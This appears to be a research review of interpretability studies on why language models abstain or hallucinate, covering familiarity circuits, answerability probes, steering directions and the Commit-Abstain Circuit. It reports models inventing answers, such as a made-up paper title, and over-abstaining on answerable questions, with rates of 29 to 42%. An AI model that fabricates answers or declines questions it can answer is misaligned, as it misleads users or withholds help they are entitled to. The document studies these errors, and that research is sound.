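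Interventions on both prompts support this explanation. With "known answer" at +5× in the Batson prompt, Haiku called him a researcher with several papers but still declined to name one. At +15×, it called him an American author famous for "The Batson Principle", a work it had made up. With "known answer" at −10× in the Karpathy prompt, Haiku apologised and asked for more context, though it still described him as the author of many influential papers. So the intervention made Haiku abstain without removing its information about him.

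In a longer version of the Karpathy reply, Haiku corrects itself and names a 2015 paper on generating image descriptions that he did co-write. It may therefore have had a right answer available when it gave the wrong one. Either way, the familiarity signal did not distinguish recognising the author from having the right title ready. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the circuit reflects any awareness of what the model knows, or only a guess based on how familiar the name is.

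### What each change should do

If the account is right, it predicts the effect of changing either signal:

| Change | Predicted behaviour | Where the effect should be largest |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken the familiarity signal | More abstention | Familiar names, including questions the model can answer |
| Strengthen the familiarity signal | Less abstention, more hallucination | Unfamiliar names |
| Weaken the "can't answer" signal | Less abstention, more hallucination | Unfamiliar names |
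| Strengthen the "can't answer" signal | More abstention | Familiar names |

Removing a familiarity feature should therefore make the model decline questions it used to answer, while removing a "can't answer" feature should make it invent answers to questions it used to decline. Removing either feature should have little effect on prompts where it was already inactive. For example, an experimenter who ablated a familiarity feature and tested only invented names might see no change and conclude that the feature was unimportant, even though removing it would have changed the responses to famous ones.

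A difference-in-means direction can combine the two signals. Questions that call for abstention should have more "can't answer" activity and less familiarity than answerable questions, so the direction from answerable questions to those that call for abstention points towards "can't answer" and away from familiarity. Subtracting it would weaken the "can't answer" signal and strengthen the familiarity signal, and both changes should increase hallucination.

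The table does not show how many of the new answers would be true, because that depends on whether another pathway has retrieved the fact. Weakening the familiarity signal could do more damage than the table shows, because in Gemma the known-entity latent also affects how strongly the heads that extract attributes attend to a name. The model might then recall fewer facts as well as decline more often.

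### How far the evidence from Haiku reaches

Lindsey and colleagues claim only that these mechanisms exist in the examples they studied. The hallucination examples are mainly the four prompts about Jordan, Batkin, Karpathy and Batson, in one model. Across all topics, they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call the published cases a biased sample. They report no abstention rate over a test set, so it is unknown how often Haiku's abstentions or hallucinations depend on this circuit.

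The replacement model is incomplete. It copies the original attention patterns without explaining them, and the graphs represent the difference between its activations and Haiku's as error terms that nobody can interpret. Those terms tend to dominate when a prompt is about something obscure, because the replacement model is less likely to have learned features for it. This is a particular weakness in a study of unfamiliar names. The method also makes inactive features hard to notice. The researchers found the inhibition by comparing two nearly identical prompts, and they might have missed it without such a pair.

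Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, includes fewer caveats. It describes declining as Claude's default behaviour and attributes it to a circuit that leads the model to report insufficient information for "any given question". The graphs make this plausible for short factual questions about a person, but they are much weaker evidence that it holds for requests that involve no name, such as one to explain photosynthesis.

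### Is declining the default in other models?

The Gemma results fit the account only in part. Removing the unknown-entity direction from the weights made Gemma 2 2B abstain less, much as suppressing "unknown name" did in Haiku. But Galeone and colleagues found that their direction for detecting invented things lowered the scores of words that open an abstention, so a signal that something is invented evidently does not have to promote abstention. For a question about the capital of Norlandia, an invented country, the prediction they read off at layer 25 was "Nor", the first piece of the name, with a probability of about 99%. The part of the activation outside the detection direction, mostly this copying of the name, was typically about 12 times as large as the part along it.

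*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026), a single-author preprint, presents the most direct challenge. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B, another small Alibaba model, 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and abstained on 147, all of which were about things after its training cutoff. On the 296 questions about earlier facts, 153 of them deliberately obscure, it gave 156 wrong answers and never abstained.

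Kazei also searched 32,768 sparse autoencoder latents for ones that distinguish abstentions from wrong answers. Several were typical of abstentions, including one that promotes the word "As", which usually begins "As of my knowledge cutoff". The latents most typical of wrong answers tracked topics and phrasing, and none indicated that an answer was made up. Kazei concludes that Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer by default and abstains only when something triggers it, whereas Haiku declines by default. However, the autoencoder was trained on the base version of the model and captured only about half of the variation in these activations, so it could have missed a marker for made-up answers.

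On questions about events after the cutoff, Llama 3.2 3B abstained on 475 of the 487 it failed to answer correctly, compared with about a third for Qwen. Kazei therefore groups Llama with Haiku and suggests that the default depends on how developers train a model after pretraining. Llama 3's developers describe a stage that generates abstentions for questions the model had answered confidently and wrongly, and Kazei found no counterpart in the Qwen3 report.

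This is a reasonable explanation for the difference in behaviour, but an abstention rate isn't enough to establish whether a model declines by default. Nearly all of the questions about later events name a year, so Llama could be answering by default and declining these questions because of their recent dates. Qwen's wrong answers don't settle the matter either. A typical obscure question is who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The Academy Awards are a familiar topic, so even if Qwen declines by default, a circuit like Haiku's might let it answer, as Haiku's did with Karpathy.

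Weakening the abstention signal cannot distinguish the two accounts, because both predict that the model will answer more often. They differ on what a model does when neither the familiarity features nor the features for unfamiliar names or recent dates are active. A test would set both groups of features to zero, leave the "can't answer" features unchanged, and count how often the model still declines.

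## Knowing the name, knowing the answer, and having an answerable question

Haiku recognised Karpathy's name but still credited him with the wrong paper, so familiarity with a name does not mean that the model has the answer. Four properties of a question affect whether a model should abstain: whether the name in it is familiar, whether the model can answer that particular question, whether any text the user supplies contains the answer, and whether an answer exists at all.

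Researchers often compute a direction from prompts that differ in several of these properties at once. A question about an invented novel has an unfamiliar title, asks for something the model cannot recall, and has no true answer. A difference-in-means direction computed from such questions could track any of the three.

### Six questions that pull the properties apart

| Question | Name familiar | Model can answer | Text sufficient | Answer exists | Right response |
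|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who taught Michael Jordan in third grade? (obscure fact, famous person) | Yes | No | No text | Yes | Abstain |
| What is the first language of a little-known member of Iceland's parliament? (guessable fact, obscure person) | No | Probably | No text | Yes | Answer, and call it a guess |
| Which sport did Michael Joordan play? (misspelt famous name) | Yes, if the model sees past the spelling | Yes | No text | Yes | Answer, and mention the spelling |
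| Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? (fictional title that sounds real) | No | No | No text | No | Abstain, and say that it knows of no such novel |
| When did the NBA add the three-point line? (asked about a passage on a soccer league) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Say that the passage lacks the answer, and answer from memory only if the user allows it |
| When did Michael Jordan retire? (unstated ambiguity) | Yes | Yes | No text | Three | Ask which retirement, or list all three |

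A model that abstained only when a name was unfamiliar would make up a teacher for Jordan and decline an easy question about the Icelandic politician. It might also decline the question about "Michael Joordan", because the misspelling activated Gemma's unknown-entity latent.

A signal for whether the model can answer would handle these cases but not the NBA question. Many models know that the league adopted the three-point line in 1979, but a user who wants an answer from the passage needs to be told that the passage doesn't contain one. None of these tests would flag the ambiguous question, because a model can know that Jordan retired in 1993, 1999 and 2003 without knowing which retirement the user meant.

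### Estimating whether the model can answer

In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) estimate, before the model starts its reply, whether it can answer a question. They place a question inside the knowledge boundary if the model answers it correctly when it always picks the most probable next token. This test is quick and repeatable, but it tries only one wording, so some "unknown" labels may be wrong.

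Their method needs no training. The prompt asks the model whether it is capable of answering the question accurately, yes or no, and the researchers compare the scores of those two words:

P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = (w₍Yes₎ − w₍No₎)·h

Here h is the final vector at the last token, and w₍Yes₎ and w₍No₎ are the vectors the model uses to score those words as the next token. P(Yes) therefore depends only on the component of h along w₍Yes₎ − w₍No₎. This difference is also a direction, but it comes from the model's output vocabulary rather than from contrasting examples. An improved score, Internal Confidence, applies the same formula at every layer and at several of the last tokens, then takes a weighted average. The weights are proportional to e^(−d²), where d is the distance from the last layer or token. Relative to the weight at d = 0, the weight is 0.37 one step away and 0.02 two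 steps away.

Averaged over sets of trivia, science and mathematics questions, Internal Confidence had an AUROC of 0.598 for Phi-3 mini, 0.642 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.671 for Qwen2.5 14B. Plain P(Yes) did as well for Phi but worse for Llama (0.555) and Qwen (0.609). The best single result was 0.719, for Qwen on trivia. In that test, the scores differed from Qwen's actual accuracy by an average of 26.5 percentage points, so they also make poor probabilities. The method's main advantage is speed. It took 0.3 seconds per mathematics problem, while methods that examine a finished answer took 10 to 180 seconds. The best of those had an AUROC of 0.685, compared with 0.668 for Internal Confidence.

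Whether a model can answer a question also differs from whether the question has an answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) compared the two on SelfAware, a dataset that mixes factual questions with ones nobody can settle, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics. In five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, probes that predicted whether a question had an answer reached AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99, while probes that predicted whether the model would answer a factual question correctly reached only 0.59 to 0.88.

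Wagner then trained a probe on only unanswerable questions and correctly answered ones, and applied it to factual questions the model had got wrong. If the probe had learned to detect what the model could not answer, it should have grouped the wrongly answered questions with the unanswerable ones. Instead, it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98, and the average score of the wrongly answered questions was 71% to 85% of the way from the unanswerable average to the correctly answered average.

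This is good evidence that the probe tracks something other than the model's own ability. It is less certain that the probe tracks whether an answer exists, because a classifier given only the words of each question reached 0.87. The probe may partly be distinguishing philosophical questions from trivia.

### A direction for passages that lack the answer

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, studied whether a supplied text is sufficient. Each prompt contained a passage and a question, and told the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage did not contain the answer. They used Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B with four datasets:

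- SQuAD 2.0, which pairs Wikipedia passages with questions that look answerable but may not be.
- RepLiQA, whose documents people wrote for the purpose and kept off the web, so that a model cannot answer from memory.
- Natural Questions, made of real search queries. The unanswerable versions pair the query with a similar passage that lacks the answer.
- MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. The unanswerable versions replace a passage that contains one of the facts.

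They computed a difference-in-means direction, without scaling it to length one, for every layer and for each of the tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. They chose among these candidates by effect, adding each one at its own layer and token on separate validation questions and recording the probability p that the reply would begin with "un", the first token of "unanswerable". A candidate's score is the average of

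log(p / (1 − p))

which is 0 when p = 0.5 and about 2.2 when p = 0.9. The winner came from layer 16 of 32 in Llama and layer 26 or 27 of 48 in Gemma.

The classifier labels a new question unanswerable if the component of the question's activation along the chosen direction exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the one that comes closest, on validation questions, to flagging every unanswerable question and no answerable one.

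The selected direction also controls abstention. At their strongest positive setting, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. At the strongest negative setting, these figures fell to 19.4% and 2.0%. The increase is unsurprising because the selection rule picks the candidate that most promotes the word "unanswerable". The direction might therefore represent the model's upcoming reply rather than a judgement about the passage.

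The comparison with prompting bears on this. Averaging the scores that Lavi and colleagues report gives the following results. The measure is macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for both kinds of question into a score out of 100:

| Method | Llama, same dataset | Llama, other datasets | Gemma, same dataset | Gemma, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies to the prompt | 72 | No training data | 76 | No training data |
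| Trained linear classifier | 87 | 66 | 88 | 69 |
| Direction, original threshold | 84 | 69 | 82 | 73 |
| Direction, threshold reset for the new dataset | | 82 | | 79 |

The direction beats the model's own replies on average, most clearly for Llama on RepLiQA, where it scores 96 and the replies score 68. So the activations hold information that the replies do not reflect. For Gemma, however, the replies were slightly better on Natural Questions and MuSiQue. Lavi and colleagues compare the direction only with two prompts and the classifier. A fairer comparison would have used the probability of "un" with its own adjustable threshold, since that probability may be higher for unanswerable questions but still too low to change the reply.

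On unfamiliar datasets, the threshold matters more than the direction. With its original threshold, Llama's SQuAD direction flagged 98% of the unanswerable questions in MuSiQue, but also 84% of the answerable ones. With a new threshold, it flagged 77% of the unanswerable questions and 23% of the answerable ones. Resetting the threshold requires labelled questions from the new dataset, and the paper describes no such adjustment for the classifier, so the direction's lead of 10 points or more in the table partly reflects this extra information. With the original thresholds, the lead is 3 or 4 points.

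The researchers also read 100 misclassified questions from SQuAD and Natural Questions. They attributed 53 of the errors to the direction and 26 to wrong labels in the datasets. Most of the remaining questions were badly worded or had an answer in the passage that wasn't clearly tied to the question. One question asked for the name of a "MAC agent", where the passage mentions "MCA agent Lew Wasserman". The dataset labels it unanswerable, but the direction classified it as answerable, which is arguably more useful when a name is misspelt.

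### What transfer between datasets can show

The passage-based directions partly carry over to other kinds of question. With a reset threshold, they scored 71 to 79 on SelfAware. They scored only 59 to 62 on CREPE, a collection of online questions, some of which rest on a false assumption, where random guessing would score about 50. Lavi and colleagues conclude that the signal extends beyond reading comprehension.

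Successful transfer shows that two datasets share something that the direction picks up, but this need not be unanswerability. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on only the words of the questions in SelfAware and tested it on a second dataset of questions that nobody can answer, then did the reverse. It reached AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.91, because both datasets took their answerable questions from trivia collections and the others from elsewhere. In the experiments by Lavi and colleagues, Natural Questions and MuSiQue both use swapped passages, and all four datasets use the instruction to reply "unanswerable". A direction that represented either a poor match between passage and question or preparation to say that word would also transfer.

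Transfer also does not show that two datasets have the same direction. Suppose the average unanswerable and answerable questions in one dataset are a distance D apart along that dataset's own direction. Along another dataset's direction, at an angle θ to the first, they are D cos θ apart. At 60 degrees they are D/2 apart, which may be enough to classify most questions correctly.

A probe's failure to transfer is just as hard to interpret. Kamiński and colleagues trained probes in six models on three kinds of question: mathematics problems with missing information, questions about passages that don't contain the answer, and questions that nobody can answer. The probes transferred well between mathematics datasets, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.97, and between passage datasets, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.90. Between mathematics and SQuAD, a passage dataset, AUROCs ranged across models from 0.66 to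 0.94 at one choice of layers and from 0.38 to 0.94 at another.

Probes trained on SelfAware were nearly perfect on that dataset but scored about chance (0.46 to 0.57) on one of the mathematics sets. The researchers leave open whether the two kinds of question have separate directions. The poor transfer looks like evidence for a separate "nobody knows" direction, but transfer rose above 0.65 in three of the six models when the researchers removed the part of each activation that they could predict from the question's words.

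Familiarity is easier to tell apart from sufficiency. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on SQuAD activations from Gemma 2. They tested it on short texts that mention either a celebrity, such as Gerard Butler, or an unknown person, such as Tania Scott, and then ask for that person's age. The probe was about 90% accurate on SQuAD but did badly on these texts, as expected if it tracks sufficiency, because neither kind of text gives an age. A search on the celebrity texts found latents that separated the two groups, and they were different from those found on SQuAD.

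The closest evidence on ambiguous questions comes from conversations in which the user reveals a task one requirement at a time. Kamiński and colleagues labelled 1,661 points in 423 such conversations by whether the model had enough information yet. Probes trained on single questions usually indicated that it had enough one or two turns too early. Probes trained on the conversations reached 0.925 to 0.935, but a classifier that saw only the user's words reached 0.91. Ambiguity in a question such as "When did Jordan retire?" is probably harder to detect, because the question seems complete, while the unfinished conversations are missing a requirement.

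### Does the direction track odd wording?

Questions that call for abstention often sound strange. They mention countries nobody has heard of, rest on false assumptions or ask about things nobody can know. A direction computed from them might track how implausible or unusual the text is, and a model may well be less likely to answer such questions for reasons unrelated to its knowledge.

MuSiQue provides the best evidence against this objection. In the version that Kamiński and colleagues used, every question appears once with a sufficient text and once without, so the question's wording can't show which text it was paired with. The classifier based on words alone scored 0.48, no better than chance, while probes trained on SQuAD scored 0.84 to 0.90. Only a weaker objection remains, that the probes might be detecting an odd pairing of question and passage.

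The case is less settled for questions without a passage. On CREPE, where both kinds of question come from the same forum, Wagner found that words alone gave an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.74 to 0.78 for difference-in-means directions, so vocabulary explains little of the result. Implausibility could explain more, because a false assumption is usually less plausible than a true one, and a model may have no better way of noticing that it is false. Wagner also tested Gemma 2 2B on ordinary factual questions about real and invented countries. A probe trained on SelfAware reached 0.76 on these questions, although the two sets share almost no vocabulary, and a probe trained on the country questions reached 0.64 on SelfAware. Invented countries have unusual names, so the two sets might have oddness in common.

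A direct test would vary plausibility and answerability independently. For example, the question of which animal produces cube-shaped droppings sounds like a joke but has an answer, the wombat, while the question of who wrote *Starlight Reverie* sounds ordinary but has none. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) ran a similar test for grammar, training probes on plausible sentences and trying them on implausible ones, where the signal weakened only slightly. A test for abstention would compute a direction from ordinary-sounding questions and apply it to strange ones. If the wombat question scored as high as the unanswerable ones, the objection would be right. None of the studies of abstention described here reports this test, so directions computed from invented names or philosophical questions remain more open to the objection than those computed from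 passages.

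## Why a model that registers an unanswerable question still answers

Lavi and colleagues found that a direction in Llama's activations often identified questions that couldn't be answered from the passage better than Llama's replies did. The activations can therefore contain a signal that a question is unanswerable while the model answers it anyway. The signal may be missing or too weak on the questions the model gets wrong, or it may be present but have too little effect on the reply.

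A high AUROC over a whole dataset doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Suppose a model answers 27 of 100 unanswerable questions and a probe detects 90 of the 100. If the ten it missed are all among the 27, the signal was missing from ten of the failures and ineffective in the other 17. If the probe instead detected 73 and missed exactly the 27 that the model answered, the signal would be missing from every failure, so there would be no gap between detection and behavior to explain.

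Better evidence would come from comparing the signal's strength on unanswerable questions that the model answers and on those where it abstains. Intervening on the signal would also help. If it is present but ineffective, strengthening it on the questions the model wrongly answers should make the model abstain, ideally without affecting answerable questions. Three studies from 2026 each provide part of this evidence, and they argue that the model answers mostly because it fails to use the signal.

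### Measuring how far the model leans towards an answer

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the moment just before the reply begins. At that point the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, which it then converts into a probability. The researchers listed 17 tokens that usually open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Insufficient" and "I" (as in "I don't know"), and counted every other token as the start of an answer. The margin is the highest logit among the answering tokens minus the highest among the abstaining ones:

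Δ = z₍answer₎ − z₍abstain₎

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The margin's sign matched what the model did in its full reply 97.6% of the time, so the first token is a good predictor of whether the model will answer.

The margin can be split up because the residual stream is a sum. Each logit is the dot product of the final residual-stream vector with a vector u for that token, plus a constant. If component k of the model, an attention head or a feed-forward network, added the vector cₖ to the residual stream, then its contribution to the margin is

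vₖ = (u₍answer₎ − u₍abstain₎)·cₖ

and the margin is the sum of all these contributions and a term for the constants and the embedding. The model also rescales the final vector before computing the logits, so the researchers hold the scaling factor fixed. A positive vₖ favours an answer and a negative one favours abstaining.

One of their example questions is whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The dataset labels this an open research problem, but Llama 3.2 3B replied that data sharing and patient engagement can help. The margin was +7.94. A single feed-forward network about two thirds of the way through the model contributed +8.27, and later components offset only part of this, including −2.29 and −2.73 from two other feed-forward networks. However, Llama's reply is not obviously wrong, so the example depends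 on accepting the dataset's label.

They computed the margin for ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on the passage datasets SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue and on KUQ, which contains questions with no definitive answer. Across the 30 model-dataset pairs, the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, ranging from 0.640 to 0.913. So the signal reaches the model's output scores, but the margin still favoured an answer on 27% of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in Qwen3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B.

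The paper presents this as a tendency to overcommit, but its detailed results also show the opposite error. Averaged over the same models and datasets, the margin favoured abstaining on 29% of answerable questions. On MuSiQue, the models leaned towards answering only 10% of the unanswerable questions and towards abstaining on 42% of the answerable ones. A generally weak abstention signal cannot explain that result. The balance between answering and abstaining seems to depend on the kind of question.

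### Finding the components that matter

To find which components affect the margin, Nguyen and colleagues multiplied each candidate's output by an adjustable gate between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on), leaving the model's weights unchanged. They first trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued training from that point in two separate runs, one that also pushed every gate toward 1 and one that also pushed every gate toward 0.

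Most components followed the pressure. The researchers called a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open despite pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed despite pressure to open. They tested 72 to 87 candidates per model from ten random starting points and kept a component only if it received the same label in at least eight runs. These components, which they call the Commit-Abstain Circuit, made up 2.0% to 11.8% of each model, with a median of 5.2%. The margin computed from the circuit alone had the same sign as the full margin in 88.4% of cases.

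The two labels are easy to misread, because they depend on where a component contributes more to the margin and not on whether it favours an answer. The first example in this table is from the paper, and the second is invented:

| Average contribution on answerable questions | Average contribution on unanswerable questions | Label |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | +1.5 | Abstention-promoting |
| 0 | −2 | Commitment-promoting |

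The first component pushes the model toward answering whether or not the question is answerable. The second pushes it toward abstaining only when the question is unanswerable, as a useful abstention signal would. The second still counts as commitment-promoting because its contribution is higher on answerable questions.

### Do late abstention signals fail to outweigh earlier ones?

The researchers conclude that commitment to answering builds up in the earlier layers, and that abstention signals arrive later and are often too weak to reverse it. The best evidence is the running total of contributions through the layers, which does not depend on the labels. On unanswerable questions, the total rises towards an answer over the first 80% of the layers, whether the model goes on to answer or abstain. The total then drops sharply if the model abstains. If the model answers, the total keeps rising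 until about 90% of the way through before falling. The model therefore seems to answer by default, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku abstains by default.

But a running total counts only what each component adds directly to the final scores. Early components also affect the reply through later ones, which use their output, and the total counts that influence as part of the later components' contributions. A signal that a question is unanswerable could therefore be present long before it appears in the margin. The positions of the labelled components are weaker evidence. Commitment-promoting components outnumber the others in the first 60% of the layers in every model, but in Gemma 3 4B the average positions of the two kinds differ by only 2% of the model's depth.

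The ablation tests complicate the account further. Removing the abstention-promoting components switched 17.1% of all test questions from abstaining to answering and 7.8% from answering to abstaining. This net shift toward answering was expected, but most of it came from Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4 mini. Without those two models, the averages are 9.2% and 9.5%. Removing the commitment-promoting components should have made the models abstain more, but it switched 31.7% of questions to answering and only 3.4% to abstaining. It also lowered the margin's AUROC by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for removing the same number of random components.

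Nguyen and colleagues call this result counterintuitive and explain that the commitment-promoting components maintain the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions. The result is less surprising given the labelling rule. If some components labelled commitment-promoting push the model towards abstaining on unanswerable questions, as in the invented example, removing them removes part of the abstention signal.

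Amplification fits the labels better. Multiplying the outputs of each kind of component by up to three had these average effects:

| Components amplified | Answerable questions on which the model abstains | Unanswerable questions that the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Commitment-promoting | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Abstention-promoting | 41.5% | 19.7% |

Each change reduced one error by about as much as it increased the other, so neither made the model better at telling the questions apart.

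The effects of the two kinds of components diverged at multiples of 10 to 1,000. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components almost eliminated abstention on answerable questions, but even the most extreme amplification of the abstention-promoting ones left many unanswerable questions answered. The researchers infer that the abstention signal is intrinsically weaker, but the definition of the margin could also produce this difference. Only 17 tokens count as abstaining, so if an extreme multiple breaks the model and an arbitrary token scores highest, that token will almost certainly count as an answer. In several models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, the rate of wrong answers at a multiple of 100 had returned to exactly its level without amplification.

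### Using the circuit to decide when to abstain

If the circuit contains information that the final margin loses, a classifier trained on the individual contributions should be more accurate than the model about whether to answer. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network on the contributions of the 16 to 64 components in each circuit. It classified 81.4% of cases correctly, 12.2 points more than the sign of the margin. A network trained on the same number of components from outside the circuit scored 69.4%, about the same as the margin, so the gain depends on which components are used. Without further training, the classifier also beat the margin on two other datasets in every model tested.

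Most of the gain comes from answering more questions rather than preventing hallucinations. The over-abstention rate fell from 32.0% to 12.7%, while the share of unanswerable questions answered fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5%, calculated from the reported accuracies. On MuSiQue, that share rose from about 12% to 26% because the classifier corrected the models' excessive abstention there.

The gain also varied by dataset, from 21.6 points on KUQ to 8.0 on SQuAD and 7.0 on MuSiQue. Classifiers given only the words of a question could often distinguish questions that nobody can answer from trivia. Some of the information the network recovers on KUQ may therefore be about the question's style.

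In the researchers' second example, a passage states that many of the Labour party's key figures were not returned to parliament, and the question asks whose key figures were returned. Ministral 3B replied that Labour's did not return, which the dataset counts as a failure to abstain even though it corrects the false premise. The circuit's contributions added up to −5.22, which favored abstaining, but the full margin was +1.37, which favored answering. The abstention signal was outweighed by the rest of the model, not by commitment within the circuit. The small network chose to abstain, which is correct by the dataset's standard. This suggests that reading the signal separately can help when the model's full margin favors answering.

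### Impossible mathematics and code

*Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) uses questions whose answerability is easier to verify. Its impossible prompts break a formal rule. Examples include the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined, and the Python expression `(1).startswith("1")`, which causes an error because numbers have no such method. Models sometimes answered 0 to the first and True to the second. Du and Hu wrote 800 pairs of prompts in mathematics and 800 in code, each matching an impossible prompt with a similar possible one. They balanced the lengths so that length alone could not distinguish the two kinds.

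To reduce variation in topic and format, the method first removes from every activation its components along the 100 directions in which the possible prompts varied most. It then takes the difference between the mean remaining activations for impossible and possible prompts. In 11 chat models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, the resulting direction separated the two kinds of prompts with an average AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.907 without the removal. Difficulty does not seem to explain this separation, because the method separated hard from easy possible prompts with an AUROC of only 0.61.

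The AUROC varies widely around the average, depending on the type of problem. Across eight models, it was 0.97 or higher for division by zero, but between 0.67 and 0.87 for trigonometric functions and as low as 0.55 for inverting a matrix that has no inverse. A zero after a division sign is visible in the prompt, whereas seeing that the cotangent of −540° is undefined requires working out that −540° is a multiple of 180°. So the signal is weakest where recognising the impossibility takes a calculation. The model's wrong answer about the cotangent may be an ordinary mistake, made without any internal sign that something was wrong.

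Du and Hu also computed a direction from behaviour. Using only impossible prompts, they subtracted the mean activation when the model answered anyway from the mean when it pointed out the problem. The cosine between this direction and the first averaged 0.40, on a scale where 1 means perfectly aligned and about 0 means unrelated. It ranged from 0.16 to 0.59 over six combinations of model and dataset. Du and Hu conclude that recognition is only partly connected to behaviour.

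A positive cosine also means that the impossible prompts the model answered had, on average, a smaller component along the recognition direction than those where it noticed the problem. At least part of the failure is therefore associated with a weaker signal. A high overall AUROC leaves out this comparison between failures and successes. The paper describes the failure as one of routing, meaning that the signal exists but does not reach whatever produces abstention. The comparison supports a mixture of routing failure and a weaker signal.

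Part of the argument for routing is that the recognition direction is nearly perpendicular to the safety-refusal direction, with an average cosine of 0.087, which a later section interprets. In six base models, the same method detected impossible mathematics with an average AUROC of about 0.98, so the signal exists before chat training. The angle between the two directions was also nearly the same before and after that training. Base models do not follow instructions reliably enough to produce the behaviour-defined direction, so it is unknown whether chat training strengthened the link between recognition and behaviour.

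### Steering along the recognition direction

To test whether the direction affects replies, Du and Hu added it to the activations on possible prompts and subtracted it on impossible ones, in four models. They counted only prompts that the unaltered model had handled correctly, measured the share on which its behaviour changed, and subtracted the share that changed under a random direction of the same length. These are the differences in percentage points, each at the best of four strengths. The paper treats 30 points as the threshold for a strong effect:

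| Model | Mathematics, added to possible prompts | Mathematics, subtracted from impossible prompts | Code, added to possible prompts | Code, subtracted from impossible prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 33 | 38 | 35 | 44 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Below 30 | 48 | 35 | 40 |
| Qwen3 14B | Below 30 | Below 30 | 37 | 52 |
| Qwen3 8B | Below 30 | 42 | 22 | 24 |

The frequently quoted range of 33 to 52 points therefore covers the ten successful tests out of 16. Most of the others failed because the model started producing broken text before the steering had much effect. Mistral was the least prone to this. At the second-highest steering strength, 9.5% of its replies were broken, compared with 31.5% to 45.5% for the other models.

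These results show that the direction can affect behaviour, but they come from making the model report a problem where there is none or miss one it would have noticed. If the signal is present but ineffective when the model answers an impossible prompt, strengthening it should make the model refuse. An earlier, cruder sweep, which identified refusals by keywords, did add the direction to impossible prompts. At the best overall setting for each combination of model and dataset, refusals rose by at most 43 points more than under a random direction, and in several combinations they did not rise. In one Qwen model, the strength that produced the most refusals of impossible mathematics also made the model refuse every possible prompt.

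The effects on factual questions were also weaker. The researchers tested these with pairs of SQuAD questions about the same passage. When they added the direction, the models claimed that an answer was missing more often on answerable questions than when they added a random direction, by 4 to 24 percentage points. The researchers could not measure the effect of subtracting the direction, because the unaltered models correctly abstained on at most four unanswerable questions in each test.

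Abstention also means something different here. On impossible prompts, the models abstained by saying that the expression was undefined or naming the error that Python would raise, and almost never said "I cannot" or "I don't know". Steering mainly changed replies of this kind. Such a reply declines to give a value, but it is also the correct answer, so these results may not carry over to a model that lacks a fact.

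Language models labelled most of these replies, and the first author reviewed uncertain cases but not every reply. A second round of labelling, also by a language model, overturned 10 of 37 apparent successes for Mistral on code, although the effect at the best strength stayed at 35 points. Of the 24 measured effects, 17 were smaller than under the earlier keyword scoring. One apparent effect of 34 points on factual questions fell to 4 once broken text no longer counted as a change in behaviour.

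### Separate directions for the problem and the verdict

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) looked for two signals in models' written working on mathematics problems. The study used 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, made by removing necessary information or adding a contradiction. In one variant, the task is to count the licence plates with two letters that must be both different and the same. Llama 3.1 8B worked through it and answered 1,170.

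Their "knowledge" probe predicts whether the problem is really solvable, and their "verbalization" probe predicts whether the model's working treats it as solvable, as judged by a larger language model. In all seven models tested, the second was easier to predict. The cosines between the two directions ranged from 0.255 to 0.647, so the directions overlap but are distinct. The researchers ran steering experiments on four of the models:

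| Model | Knowledge probe, AUROC | Verbalization probe, AUROC | Cosine | Effect of steering on abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.655 | 0.844 | 0.255 | None |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.814 | 0.884 | 0.380 | None |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.790 | 0.831 | 0.473 | Increase |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.824 | 0.850 | 0.647 | Increase |

On unsolvable problems, replies that abstained differed from replies that made up a solution more in their verbalization score than in their knowledge score. The researchers conclude that fabrication mostly reflects a change in what the model expresses rather than what it knows. They also warned the model in the prompt that a problem might be, or probably was, unsolvable. In Gemma, the stronger warning changed only the verbalization probe's prediction in 55.2% of cases and only the knowledge probe's in 8.4%.

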